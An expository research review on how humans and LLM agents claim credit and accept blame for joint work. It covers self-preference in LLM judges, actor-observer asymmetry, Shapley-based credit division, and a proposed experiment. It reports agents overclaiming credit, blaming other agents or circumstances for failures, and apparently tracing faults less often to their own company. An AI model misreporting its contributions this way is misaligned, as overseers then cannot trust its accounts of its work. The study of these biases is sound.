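If people overclaim because they neglect others' contributions, thinking about those contributions should lower their claims. Caruso and colleagues tested this in their survey of co-authors. They asked one group only for their own share of the work. The other group wrote down their co-authors' initials, thought about what each had done, and then gave a percentage for every author, including themselves.

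This exercise lowered the average total from 140% to 123%. Adjusted for team size and author order, the reduction in claims was about 4.5 percentage points. In another experiment, 70 people recalled a past group project, and the average total was 154% without the exercise and 125% with it.

The exercise gave people no new information, so some of what they had left out must already have been in their memories. This favours availability over ignorance of the others' work as the explanation. But the exercise also made people fit everyone's percentages into a total of 100%, which may lower claims by itself. The result also doesn't rule out motive, because an inflated claim is harder to justify to oneself after thinking through what each colleague did.

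Considering the other members of a group first can make people claim too little credit. In a further experiment, Caruso and colleagues had 34 groups of four people take turns writing sentences of an essay at a shared computer. Two members of each group wrote 15 sentences each and the other two wrote five each. Members who stated only their own share claimed 25.6% on average, which adds up to about 102% per group, so they hardly overclaimed. Those who first considered the others claimed only 21%, for a total of about 84%.

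The exercise also affected how people felt about their groups. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average rating without the exercise and the second is the average with it, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Group | Rating | Those who contributed more | Those who contributed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-authors | Interest in a new project together | 4.64 → 4.67 | 4.90 → 5.53 |
| People who listed three or ten contributions | Wish to work together again | 5.36 → 4.08 | 5.23 → 5.38 |
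| Essay groups | Enjoyment | 4.15 → 3.65 | 3.65 → 5.12 |
| Recalled cooperative groups | Wish to work together again | 4.55 → 3.50 | 5.86 → 5.62 |

Only the essay experiment controlled how much people actually contributed. The people who listed three contributions only felt they had done more, and in the other two experiments "more" refers to how much people claimed.

Caruso and colleagues conclude that considering others can have a drawback, because the people who did most notice how little the others did. The ratings only partly support this. In all four experiments, those who had contributed more were less positive after the exercise than those who had contributed less. But among the co-authors, the gap widened because those who claimed less credit became more positive, and in the essay groups most of the change also came from those who had written less. High contributors became clearly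 less willing to work together again in only two of the experiments.

The gap did not appear in competitive groups, where members were recognized for their individual contributions. People who did most of the work in these groups may have felt they had already been rewarded.

### Where the explanations differ

The explanations make different predictions when everyone has the same information, when more is at stake and when the outcome is bad:

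| Explanation | Equal information | Higher stakes | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Overclaiming continues if one's own acts are easier to recall | Little change unless people make an effort to recall others' work | Too much blame for acts that people remember |
| Greenwald's biases | Overclaiming continues, because people remember best what they produced | More credit for success; the effect on egocentricity is unknown | Egocentricity increases blame and beneffectance reduces it |
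| Motive | Overclaiming continues where the facts leave room for interpretation | More overclaiming if a large share brings money or esteem | Too little blame, unless accepting it looks good |
| Lopsided information | Overclaiming disappears | No change unless people find out more | Too much blame, because people see more of their own mistakes |

No experiment has made information perfectly equal. The people who solved riddles overclaimed even though they could reread the whole chat. That is hard to explain by unequal information alone, although nobody could read the others' thoughts. The essay writers watched each other work and barely overclaimed. If active production caused overclaiming, we would expect more of it here, since each person had written some sentences and only read the rest. But they made their claims only moments later, when memories may not yet have differed much. They also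 thought the essay was poor, so they had little reason to want credit for it.

The effect of higher stakes depends on what people stand to gain. The sliding-puzzle players claimed more when a higher claim paid more, as the motive explanation predicts. Caruso and colleagues found no difference in claims between people who recalled competitive groups and those who recalled cooperative ones, but those people were describing finished projects in a questionnaire, so a larger claim gained them nothing.

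Bad outcomes should provide the clearest test of motive, because a wish to look good should lower people's claims of responsibility, while availability and lopsided information should raise them. But experiments on failure have had conflicting results, and availability could explain low claims as well as high ones. Some failures come from omissions, such as forgetting to book a room, which leave little to recall. People might accept too little blame for these even if they had no wish to protect themselves, so a fair test of motive has to compare successes and failures whose causes are equally easy to remember.

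## What would count as the same bias in an AI agent

An AI agent that puts its share of a joint program at 70% may have the egocentric bias that Ross and Sicoly found in people, but it may instead have one of several other biases or be honestly interpreting a vague question. To find out whether agents have egocentric bias, an investigator has to know what share the agent deserved and rule out the other explanations.

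### Five biases in one pipeline

Suppose a planner and a coder contribute equally to every program they build, including the ones that fail, and the coder's code deserves 6 out of 10. An unbiased coder would claim half of the credit for successes and half of the blame for failures. It would give its code a 6 wherever it came across it. If a run failed, it would name the same cause whether it judged as the coder or as an onlooker. Each row of this table changes one of those answers and leaves the rest as they were:

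| Bias | Definition | A coder with only this bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egocentric bias | Overrating one's own part in a joint result, good or bad | Claims 65% of the credit for successes and 65% of the blame for failures |
| Self-serving asymmetry | Claiming more responsibility for successes than for failures | Claims 55% of the credit and 45% of the blame |
| Self-preference | Scoring one's own outputs higher than their quality warrants | Gives its own code 8 and another model's equally good code 6, with no names attached |
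| Self-attribution bias | Rating the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as one's own | Gives its code 6 when a user pastes it into a new conversation, and 8 when it appears as the coder's own earlier turn |
| Actor-observer asymmetry | Blaming circumstances as the one who acted, and the actor as an onlooker | Blames a faulty server when it judges as the coder, and the code when it judges as an outside reviewer |

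Over equal numbers of successes and failures, the coder with the self-serving asymmetry claims 50% on average, so its errors cancel out. The closest existing measurement of this asymmetry in agents, in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, subtracts the blame each agent accepted after bad outcomes from the credit it claimed after good ones.

Actor-observer asymmetry is a difference in how a model explains the same failure as the actor and as an observer. It is easily confused with self-serving asymmetry, a difference in how a model explains its own successes and failures, because a coder that blames the server also escapes blame. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models the same record of a failed task twice and changed only the role in the instructions, from the agent that did the task to an outside auditor. The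 model had to choose between an internal and an external cause. A model that blames the server in both roles may be wrong, but it does not show actor-observer asymmetry.

These failures were ambiguous by design, so a changed answer shows that the model was inconsistent but not which answer was wrong. The models also hadn't done the tasks. The instructions only gave them the role of the agent that had, so the experiment tests the effect of that role rather than of having done the work.

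Measuring self-preference requires a comparison with another model's work of the same quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. Without that comparison, a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones on hard questions would look biased because it would often pick its own wrong answers, even though it would pick other models' wrong answers just as often.

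### Which human causes have a counterpart

**Availability.** People may overclaim credit because their own work comes to mind more easily. The nearest equivalent for an agent is what its context window contains. A main agent often has only a summary of a subagent's work, even when the subagent is what the software developer Simon Willison calls a fresh copy of the main agent.

Suppose the main agent's context window holds 9,000 words about its own work and a 1,000-word summary of a subagent's equally valuable work. If the main agent judged contributions by the amount of text, it would claim 90% of the credit. But a summary may include the subagent's findings and leave out its dead ends, while the main agent can see all of its own failed attempts. This can make the subagent look better than it was, and the main agent might accept too much of the blame after a failed task.

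The parallel with human memory is loose. Researchers claimed less credit after thinking about what each co-author had done, but an agent can't do this if the others' work never entered its context window. A fair-minded outsider with the same one-sided record could make the same mistake. An agent that has the whole record and still gives more weight to its own part would be a closer match to availability.

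**Production.** People remember what they made better than what they heard. A language model's context window holds both its own words and its partner's, so the model has no such memory gap for that text, but it may still treat the two differently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own text after post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one test, researchers told a model there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to decide whether they had.

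To measure the effect on ratings, Khullar and colleagues independently varied whether a model had generated an action and whether the conversation presented the action as the model's own. Telling a model who had written a piece of insecure code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Ratings changed much more when the model rated code it had generated earlier in the conversation.

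People remember work more easily when they actively produced it, whether it was good or bad, so they should take more of the blame as well as more of the credit. The models instead rated their own actions more favourably, which should increase the credit they give themselves and reduce the blame.

**Habits copied from text.** Models learn from text in which people take credit and make excuses. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that when models explained the successes and failures of people in short scenarios, they tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to outside causes. The smallest model, Aya Expanse 8B, instead put more weight on luck and the difficulty of the task after both success and failure. Because these models were judging others, a model that explains its own failures by outside causes may be applying a general pattern rather than favoring itself. An investigator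 can check by asking it about another agent's failures too.

People may overclaim because they want money or esteem. An AI agent could overclaim without wanting anything, if its training rewarded reports that made its work look good.

The closest evidence comes from a second experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model to say whether a wrong answer resulted from missing evidence or from faulty reasoning. They measured how often the model blamed missing evidence when it judged as the agent that had answered, but faulty reasoning when it judged the same case as a reviewer. The results on a set of financial questions were:

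| Training | Cases with actor-observer asymmetry |
| --- | --- |
| Worked examples only | 12.4% |
| Plus rewards for correct format and correct answers | 16.8% |
| Plus rewards for correct format and correct attribution of the failure | 15.9% |
| Plus all three rewards | 5.4% |

Rewards can therefore change how a model assigns blame, in either direction. But rewarding correct attribution helped little unless the model was also rewarded for correct answers. None of the rewards depended on the model looking good, so the experiment does not directly test a counterpart of that human motive.

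### Why the true share is hard to fix

An investigator who knows exactly what each agent did may still not know what share of the credit each one deserves, because "share" can mean several things.

Suppose agent A alone would achieve a score of 60, agent B alone would achieve 20, and both together achieve 100. With neither agent the score is 0. An agent's leave-one-out contribution is the joint result minus the result without that agent:

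A: 100 − 20 = 80

B: 100 − 60 = 40

If someone asks each agent "What would be lost without you?", the honest answers are 80 and 40. They add up to 120, although neither agent has exaggerated.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's added value over every order in which the team could be assembled. If A comes first, A adds 60 and B then adds 40. If B comes first, B adds 20 and A then adds 80. The averages are

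A: (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = 70

B: (40 + 20) ÷ 2 = 30

and they add up to exactly 100.

For a team of n agents, write v(S) for the result that a group S achieves. The Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to them. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, list the properties that make this a popular way to divide credit. Agents that play equal parts get equal values, an agent that never changes the result gets zero, and the values add up to the joint result. An agent that makes the result worse can have a negative value.

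The two measures differ in how they treat what the agents achieve only by working together. In the example this is

s = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) = 100 − 60 − 20 = 20.

Let s be the joint result of two agents minus the sum of what each would achieve alone. Each agent's leave-one-out contribution includes all of s, so the two contributions add up to the joint result plus s. The Shapley value gives each agent half of s.

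If the agents can do much of each other's work, s is negative. Suppose two redundant agents would each achieve 80 alone, and together they achieve 100. Without either one the team would lose only 20, so the leave-one-out contributions add up to 40. Three reasonable questions then have quite different honest answers:

| Question | A and B, who need each other | Two redundant agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
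| What would you have achieved alone? | 60 + 20 = 80 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| What would be lost without you? | 80 + 40 = 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| What is your Shapley value? | 70 + 30 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

If a pipeline can't produce anything without its planner, its coder and its reviewer, each agent can truthfully report that 100% of the result depended on it, for a total of 300%. A total above 100% therefore proves bias only if the agents were told how to divide the credit, and a total below 100% doesn't prove modesty either.

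People's judgments of responsibility also depend on whether team members can replace each other. In *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), 61 psychology students rated, from 0 to 10, how much each of four imaginary players was to blame for their team's loss. To win, the team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed. When all four failed, A's average blame was 5.75. It fell to 3.69 if B succeeded, since the team then didn't need A. It rose to 6.95 if C and D both succeeded, because A's success would then have won the game. A model that had learned to judge responsibility in this way could give shares that don't add up to 100% even if it had no tendency to favour itself.

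The Shapley value determines how much credit each party gets, but its equal split of s is a convention. Someone could reasonably argue that A, who achieves three times as much alone, should get more than half of s.

An agent's contribution to a real pipeline is also hard to measure. If an investigator removes the planner, the coder has no plan to read and does something different. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent shows the value of having that agent at all, not the value of the message it wrote.

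Chen and colleagues instead return to a recorded point in the run, replace one message with another that the same agent could have written, rerun the rest of the pipeline, and compare the final scores. This works if the record includes everything that affects what later agents do. But it measures only the effect of choosing one message over another. If a planner always writes equally good plans, replacing one with another makes no difference to the score, so the plan gets no credit even if the program would have failed without one.

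Yang and colleagues propose replacing missing agents with a baseline, such as one that does nothing or a fixed reference model. The choice of baseline can greatly change how much credit an agent gets. A reviewer that finds nine bugs gets credit for all nine if the baseline does nothing, but for only two if the baseline is a reference model that would have found seven.

Computing Shapley values this way also requires a result for every possible group of agents, which is four groups for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, note that agents that talk to each other may answer differently in each group, so every group has to do the task afresh. For such teams, they have a judge model read the conversation log and estimate each agent's contribution. This takes less computation, but the "true"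 share is then another model's estimate.

### Other explanations for a high self-rating

Even with a precise question, an agent may rate itself above its partners because its work was better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

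A judge may also be lenient towards everyone. Chae and colleagues adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The models' average advantage for their own work was then 0.003 points, which is close to zero.

*Play Favorites* (2025) instead uses human ratings as the reference for quality. OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. So the bias can persist even without these confounds.

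An agent's place in the pipeline can also give a false impression of how it judges its own work. In Arslan (2026), *Audit Without Verification*, six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, and one of the first five steps contained a planted fault. The agents named step 1 as the source very often. This habit would make an agent at step 1 look self-critical and an agent at step 5 look as if it were shifting the blame. Arslan planted the fault at each of the five steps in 96 of the 480 cases, so that always naming the same step would be right only a fifth of the time.

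Finally, the agents may have seen different parts of the run. If an agent's claim differs from the opinion of a judge that saw the whole run, the difference could come from the agent's bias, its incomplete record, or both. To separate the two, the judge has to read only what the agent read.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Suppose a document contains 20 unrelated mistakes, and two agents each have to correct a different ten. The first agent passes the document to the second, and a verifier with the answer key counts the corrections. Because neither agent's work affects the other's, the joint score is the sum of the two scores, and s is zero. For each agent, the leave-one-out contribution, the Shapley value and the score it would have achieved alone are then the same. Zultan and colleagues used a similar approach, in which imaginary players did separate tasks that combined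 by a known rule.

The investigators would ask each agent what percentage of the team's correct fixes it had made. They would swap the agents' positions and lists of mistakes between runs so that neither order nor difficulty favoured one model. They would also make some lists harder than others, because if both agents always did equal work, an agent that answered 50% by default would look accurate.

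Three things would then vary separately.

**What the agent sees.** In one version, the agent sees a full record of both agents' work. In a second, it sees its own work in full and a summary of its partner's, and in a third, the reverse. The investigators should enforce these limits instead of asking the agent to ignore what it has seen. Arslan did this by giving each agent only the tools for the information it was allowed to read.

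The investigators vary whether the agent produced the work. In the first version, the agent makes the corrections during the conversation. In the second, a different model makes them, and the investigators insert them into the conversation as the agent's own earlier turns. In the third, the agent reads the record as an onlooker and estimates how much the agent that did the work contributed.

Inserted work is a fair test only if the agent mistakes it for its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable check, the question of whether the model wrote everything in its previous turns. Investigators should ask this after the agent has made its claim, because asking earlier could make it suspicious.

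Existing results show why a label alone is not enough. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored similarly, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. They labelled each selection as "your own selection" in one condition and as the work of "another language model" in the other. The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection, while true authorship made a difference of only 0.02. This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stating the author in words has little effect, while having generated the work has a large one.

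The tasks were different, and literary taste may be easier to sway than a judgment about insecure code. The two experiments also used different definitions of "own" work. In the experiment on story elements, each judge had made its selections in a separate run, so it had no record of making them. The pairs also had similar scores already, so true authorship was bound to have little effect. That experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model judges work it has just done. Its judges also rated quality rather than assigning shares of credit.

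**Whether the task succeeded.** The investigators can change the outcome without changing the work by moving the pass mark. A team that corrects 12 of the 20 mistakes succeeds if the pass mark is 10 and fails if it is 15. The agent has the same actions to remember in both cases. This avoids a problem with the human experiments, where failures may have left people with less to remember.

An agent can claim different shares of credit and blame without being biased. Suppose one agent corrected eight of its ten mistakes and its partner corrected four of its own ten. The first agent made 8 of the 12 corrections, or 67%, but left only 2 of the 8 remaining mistakes, or 25%. If it claims 67% of the credit and 25% of the blame, both claims are accurate. Investigators should compare each claim with the agent's true share, or use runs in which both agents corrected the same number of mistakes.

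In every version, an outside judge would read exactly the record that the agent had and estimate the same share. The agent's error then has two parts:

claim − true share = (claim − judge's estimate) + (judge's estimate − true share).

Suppose the agent's true share is 50%, the judge estimates 62% and the agent claims 70%. The judge's overestimate of 12 points comes from the record, so only the other 8 points need an explanation specific to the agent.

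This works only if the judge does not share the agent's bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that when models rated another model's behaviour, their ratings agreed with that model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. People should therefore judge at least a sample of the records.

If an agent overclaims, each possible cause predicts a different pattern:

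| Cause | Full record of both agents' work | Another model's work inserted as the agent's own | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lopsided information | Overclaiming disappears | Overclaiming continues if the record is lopsided | Too much blame if the agent sees mainly its own mistakes |
| Production gives the agent's own work more weight | Overclaiming continues | Overclaiming disappears | Too much blame |
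| Production makes the agent rate its own work more favourably | Overclaiming continues | Overclaiming shrinks or disappears | Too little blame |
| Habits copied from text | Overclaiming continues | Overclaiming continues, because the agent still has the role of a participant | Too little blame if the agent copies people's excuses |
| Reward for looking good | Overclaiming continues | Overclaiming continues if the agent takes the work for its own | Too little blame |

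Giving the outside judge the same record as the agent also tests whether lopsided information explains the overclaiming. If it does, the judge should also give the agent too much credit. It should not do so if the agent overclaims because it gives its own work more weight.

Overclaiming would look nearly the same in the experiment whether the model copied the habit from text or was rewarded for it in training. To tell these causes apart, the investigators could also compare versions of the same model from before and after training that rewards favourable reports about its own work. A habit copied from text should already appear in the earlier version. If the reward is responsible, the later version should overclaim more than the earlier one, and a third version rewarded for accurate reports should not.

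## Experiments in which AI agents divide credit and blame

Ross and Sicoly asked spouses to divide responsibility for things they had done together. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a game in which two agents make a risky decision together and then divide the credit or blame. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Noah Okada and colleagues at Caltech compare the agents' answers with those of 764 people who played the same game.

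### A game for two players

The players look for food at nine locations in a row, with a predator at the far end. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. The further forward players go, the more likely the predator is to attack, and an attack costs 10 points. Players know the rewards but have to learn the risk from experience.

Each player first played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the joint rounds, each partner privately chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint, rounded up. If one chose 3 and the other chose 6, they went to location 5, where each would win 25 points or lose 10. The partners then saw each other's choices.

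After each round, each agent privately rated the share of credit it deserved for a win, or of blame for a loss. It could answer 0 (completely my partner), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 (completely me). Each answer divides a fixed total, so the two partners' answers should add up to 1.

The game avoids two problems of earlier experiments on people. Both partners know what the other chose in every joint round, so neither has a fuller record of its own choices than of its partner's. And because attacks depend partly on chance, the same two choices can lead to a win in one round and a loss in the next.

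All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. Without further instructions, the model played more cautiously and with less variety than people, so Okada and colleagues gave each agent one of three short descriptions of its attitude to risk. The boldest was that the agent generally saw risk-taking as worthwhile. None of the descriptions mentioned credit or blame.

The human results in *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging* come from two studies, in which 250 and 514 people played online with strangers.

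### More credit for wins than blame for losses

Okada and colleagues define egocentric bias as the average credit a player claimed after wins minus the average blame accepted after losses, but this difference measures self-serving asymmetry. A player who claimed 70% of the credit and 70% of the blame would score zero.

The average difference was 3.1 percentage points for agents and 8.1 for people. The agents split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds and never claimed all of it. An agent would have a difference of about 3 points if it usually answered 50% but answered 75% after one in every eight wins.

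The agents also differed less from one another than people did. Measured in standard deviations, the asymmetry was almost as large in agents (0.43) as in people (0.48).

In *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, a Caltech news article about the human studies, lead author Wenning Deng says the result was surprising at first. Psychologists usually find this kind of bias when it is unclear who contributed what, but these players could see both choices.

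However, knowing what both players chose doesn't settle who deserves the credit. Deng suggests that bolder players credit themselves with the larger reward, while cautious players credit themselves with keeping the pair safe. When the choices are 3 and 6, both claims are reasonable, because location 5 is worth more than location 3 and is safer than location 6. Two honest players could each claim more than half the credit for such a win.

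### Adding up the claims

Partners win and lose the same rounds, so a 3.1-point asymmetry means their combined claims must average 2 × 3.1 = 6.2 points more after wins than after losses. For people, the gap is about 16 points. The asymmetry alone doesn't show whether the agents overclaimed.

To see whether the totals were above or below 100%, we can add the average claims of the more cautious and the bolder partner in rounds where they chose different locations:

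| Players and outcome | More cautious partner | Bolder partner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents, win | 43.4% | 65.6% | 109.0% |
| Agents, loss | 43.0% | 56.8% | 99.8% |
| People, win | 46.9% | 65.6% | 112.5% |
| People, loss | 30.0% | 61.9% | 91.9% |

When both agents chose the same location, each claimed exactly half of the credit or blame on average. People claimed 52.4% of the credit and 50.1% of the blame in those rounds, so two partners' claims added up to about 105% and 100%.

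The totals in the table are approximate because they combine averages across players rather than the claims of actual pairs. An agent that was the bolder partner in five rounds counts as much towards the average as one that was bolder in 55.

The human figure for the bolder partner's share of the credit, 65.6%, should also be treated with caution. It is identical to the agents' figure, and it is 3.7 points above the blame, while the paper reports an average difference of 1.9. This may not be an error, since the paper compares credit and blame within each player, and its differences don't exactly match simple subtraction in other rows either. If the true figure were 1.9 points above the blame, the total would be 110.7% instead of 112.5%, still well above 100%.

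The agents therefore overclaimed credit by about 4.5 points each when their choices differed, but their claims of blame added up to almost exactly the full amount. The spouses in Ross and Sicoly's study overclaimed responsibility for starting arguments as well as for making breakfast. Neither the agents nor the people who played this game showed that pattern. The people claimed too much of the credit and too little of the blame.

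Among people, the asymmetry between credit and blame came mainly from the cautious partner, who claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. Among agents, it came from the bolder partner, who claimed 66% of the credit and accepted 57% of the blame.

### Why the agents' credit exceeded 100%

Both partners ran on the same model and saw the same joint rounds. If the model simply gave the bolder player more credit, the bolder agent would claim more and the cautious one correspondingly less, so the total would stay at 100%. Something must have made the partners judge the same round differently.

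Each agent may have favoured itself, or the description of its attitude to risk may have influenced how it gave credit. An agent that has just read that risk-taking is worthwhile may give more credit to a bold choice, whoever made it, while a partner described as cautious may not. Comparing the totals for partners with the same description would help to separate these explanations.

Deng's suggestion about people fits the agents less well. If cautious agents had credited themselves with keeping the pair safe, they should have claimed at least half the credit, but they claimed only 43%. They gave their partner about 57%, less than the 66% the partner claimed.

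The game may also understate some biases. The agents answered without writing out any reasoning first. They saw the game's history as a table that included their own earlier answers, so an agent that had answered 0.5 a few times may have kept doing so. The table also listed an agent's moves as data, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own work more favourably mainly when it appeared as their own earlier turns in a conversation.

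People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a location showed less asymmetry (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it almost disappeared once Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. So how an agent divided credit was only weakly related to how willing it was to compromise.

### How models judge teams they are not part of

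Agents and people may divide blame differently because models judge failure in their own way, even failures they had no part in. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested this with ten models, including Llama-3.3-70B, in *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025).

The models read about pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. The descriptions gave each contestant's strength, effort as a percentage of that strength, and resulting force. The pair succeeded if their combined force was at least the weight of the box. The models then rated each contestant's credit or blame from 0 to 10.

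Suppose a strong contestant who could lift 10 units makes a 30% effort, and a weaker one who could lift only 3 makes a full effort. Each contributes 3 units, so together they fail to lift a box that weighs 8. Judged by force alone, they are equally to blame. But only the strong contestant could have tried harder, and doing so could have lifted the box. Earlier research had found that people consider both how hard each contestant tried and whether more effort could have changed the result.

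The models' judgments mostly followed force. The difference from people was clearest after failures, because judging by force and judging as people do give similar answers after successes. After successes, Llama-3.3-70B's judgments had a correlation of 0.66 with a measure based on force and 0.68 with the measure that best describes people's judgments. After failures, the correlations were 0.49 with the force measure and 0.30 with the other.

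Some small models seemed to assign blame backwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave contestants who had used more force more credit for a success, which is sensible, but also more blame for a failure. Larger models generally came closer to human judgments of failure.

This may help explain a difference in the foraging game. For each location a player went beyond their partner, people accepted 6.6 points more of the blame after a loss, while agents accepted 3.6 points more. People who think "we would have been safer if I had stayed back" will take more of the blame for a bold choice. If Llama-3.3-70B gives less weight than people do to what could have happened, its agents would accept less blame for boldness even without a self-protective bias.

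Xiang and colleagues asked for a separate rating for each contestant, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Because the models took no part in the lifting, the experiment can't show whether they favour themselves.

### An early test of success and failure

The self-serving asymmetry that Okada and colleagues measured had already appeared in a simpler test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, using short scenarios about business decisions. To measure self-serving bias, they told a model that it had succeeded at a task and asked it to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far internal factors explained its performance. In a separate prompt, they told it that it had failed at the same task.

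The score was

(rating after success − rating after failure) ÷ the larger of the two ratings,

so a model that gave the same rating both times would score zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.59 on average. A model that gave a rating of 5 after success and 2 after failure would score 0.6.

This number can't be compared with the apparently much smaller bias in the foraging game, because here the model had no partner to share the credit with and had not done the task, so it had no evidence about why it succeeded or failed. Miller and Ross argued that people can show this pattern because they expect to succeed, even if they have no wish to look good. A model may likewise assume that it is competent at business tasks.

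### One failure, two roles

An agent that did a task and an agent that reviews the work may disagree about why the task failed. Li and colleagues tested for this actor-observer asymmetry by having each model judge 200 records of ambiguous failures in both roles.

Half of the records describe failures between two agents. In one, an agent asks another to remove unused code from a file. The second agent deletes some functions, but the first probably expected it to check that the program still worked. The blame could go to the second agent for not checking, or to the first for making a vague request. An external cause in these records can therefore be another agent's mistake.

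The figures show how many of the 100 agent-agent cases had each pattern. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B are Alibaba models:

| Model | External cause as actor, internal as observer | The reverse | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 21 |

The left-hand pattern is the one psychologists describe in people. Li and colleagues add the two patterns together to measure how often the role changed the answer. The net figure is a better measure of bias, because a model that is unsure and picks a cause almost at random will also change its answer, about equally often in each direction.

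GPT-5.1 chose an external cause in 55 cases when it judged as the agent that did the work and in 35 when it judged as the observer, a net shift of 20 cases. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5, whose 33 changed answers split 23 to 10. If it had no bias and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 4% of the time.

It is less clear that the models were protecting themselves. The observer model was told it was a reviewer, whose job is to find faults in an agent's work, and it may have blamed the agent more for that reason. To find out whether the actor was too lenient or the reviewer too harsh, an experimenter would also need to ask a model with neither role.

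In the other 100 records, which describe failures between a human user and an agent, most models blamed the agent. GPT-5.1 did so in both roles in 94 cases, showed the human-like pattern in five, and showed the reverse in one.

Li and colleagues take this low figure as a sign that more capable models have less of the bias. But a model that almost always blames the agent has little room to change its answer, and GPT-5.1 showed the human-like pattern in 23 of the agent-agent cases. More likely, it treats users and other agents differently, perhaps because it was trained to accept fault when a user is unhappy. In a pipeline, an agent might apologise to its user while blaming the agent that gave it instructions.

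### Training a model to judge consistently

Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the asymmetry in Qwen3-4B, using questions where a wrong answer came from either missing evidence (an external cause) or faulty reasoning (an internal cause). In other cases, the answer was correct, so there was no error to explain.

Their method has the model first state the reaction that its role suggests, such as an executor's complaint that information is missing, then check that reaction against the evidence, and finally give a verdict. GPT-5.1 wrote training examples from the points of view of a defensive executor and a critical reviewer, both of which had to reach the same correct verdict. The model was trained on these examples, and then by reinforcement learning with the rewards described earlier.

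The table shows how often Qwen3-4B had the human-like asymmetry, and how often its verdict was right:

| Method | Asymmetry, financial questions | Correct verdicts | Asymmetry, database questions | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts for both roles | 22.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 35.4% |
| Three-step prompt, no training | 14.1% | 57.6% | 15.6% | 45.8% |
| Three steps with training | 5.4% | 71.2% | 10.2% | 61.4% |

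Much of the benefit came from telling the model to check its reaction, which requires no training. Training reduced the asymmetry further, but reinforcement learning was less useful on the database questions, where the training examples alone had already reduced the asymmetry to 10.6%.

The trained model still changed its verdict with its role on 12.4% of the financial questions and 21.9% of the database questions. Fewer than half of these changes followed the human-like pattern of favouring the actor. About 65% of the answers in the database test set were correct, so a model that always said "correct" would have been about as accurate as the trained model on those questions.

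The improvement carried over to ambiguous failures between agents, where the number of cases showing the human-like pattern fell from 29 to 11. The model became more consistent, but it may not have become fairer.

### Faults in an agent's own company

Arslan used the simulated supply chain to test behavior closer to an agent covering up for its own side. In some versions, three or six companies ran the six steps. The fault was always in one of the first five steps, and an agent that noticed it could say where it thought the fault had started.

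Agents seemed much worse at tracing faults to their own company:

| Model and number of companies | Correct when the fault was in the agent's own company | Correct when it was in another company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, three | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, six | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six | 18.5% | 63.8% |

An agent's own company is also close to it in the chain, and position alone can produce a gap like this, so the gap doesn't establish that the agents were shielding their own companies.

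Suppose six companies run one step each, and every agent from the faulty step onwards notices the fault and blames step 1. If each combination of faulty step and agent is counted once, the fault is at the agent's own step in five combinations, and the agent is right in one of them (20%). The fault is at an earlier step in 15 combinations, and the agent is right in five of them (33%). The agents therefore look less accurate when their own company is at fault, even though they ignore which company runs each step.

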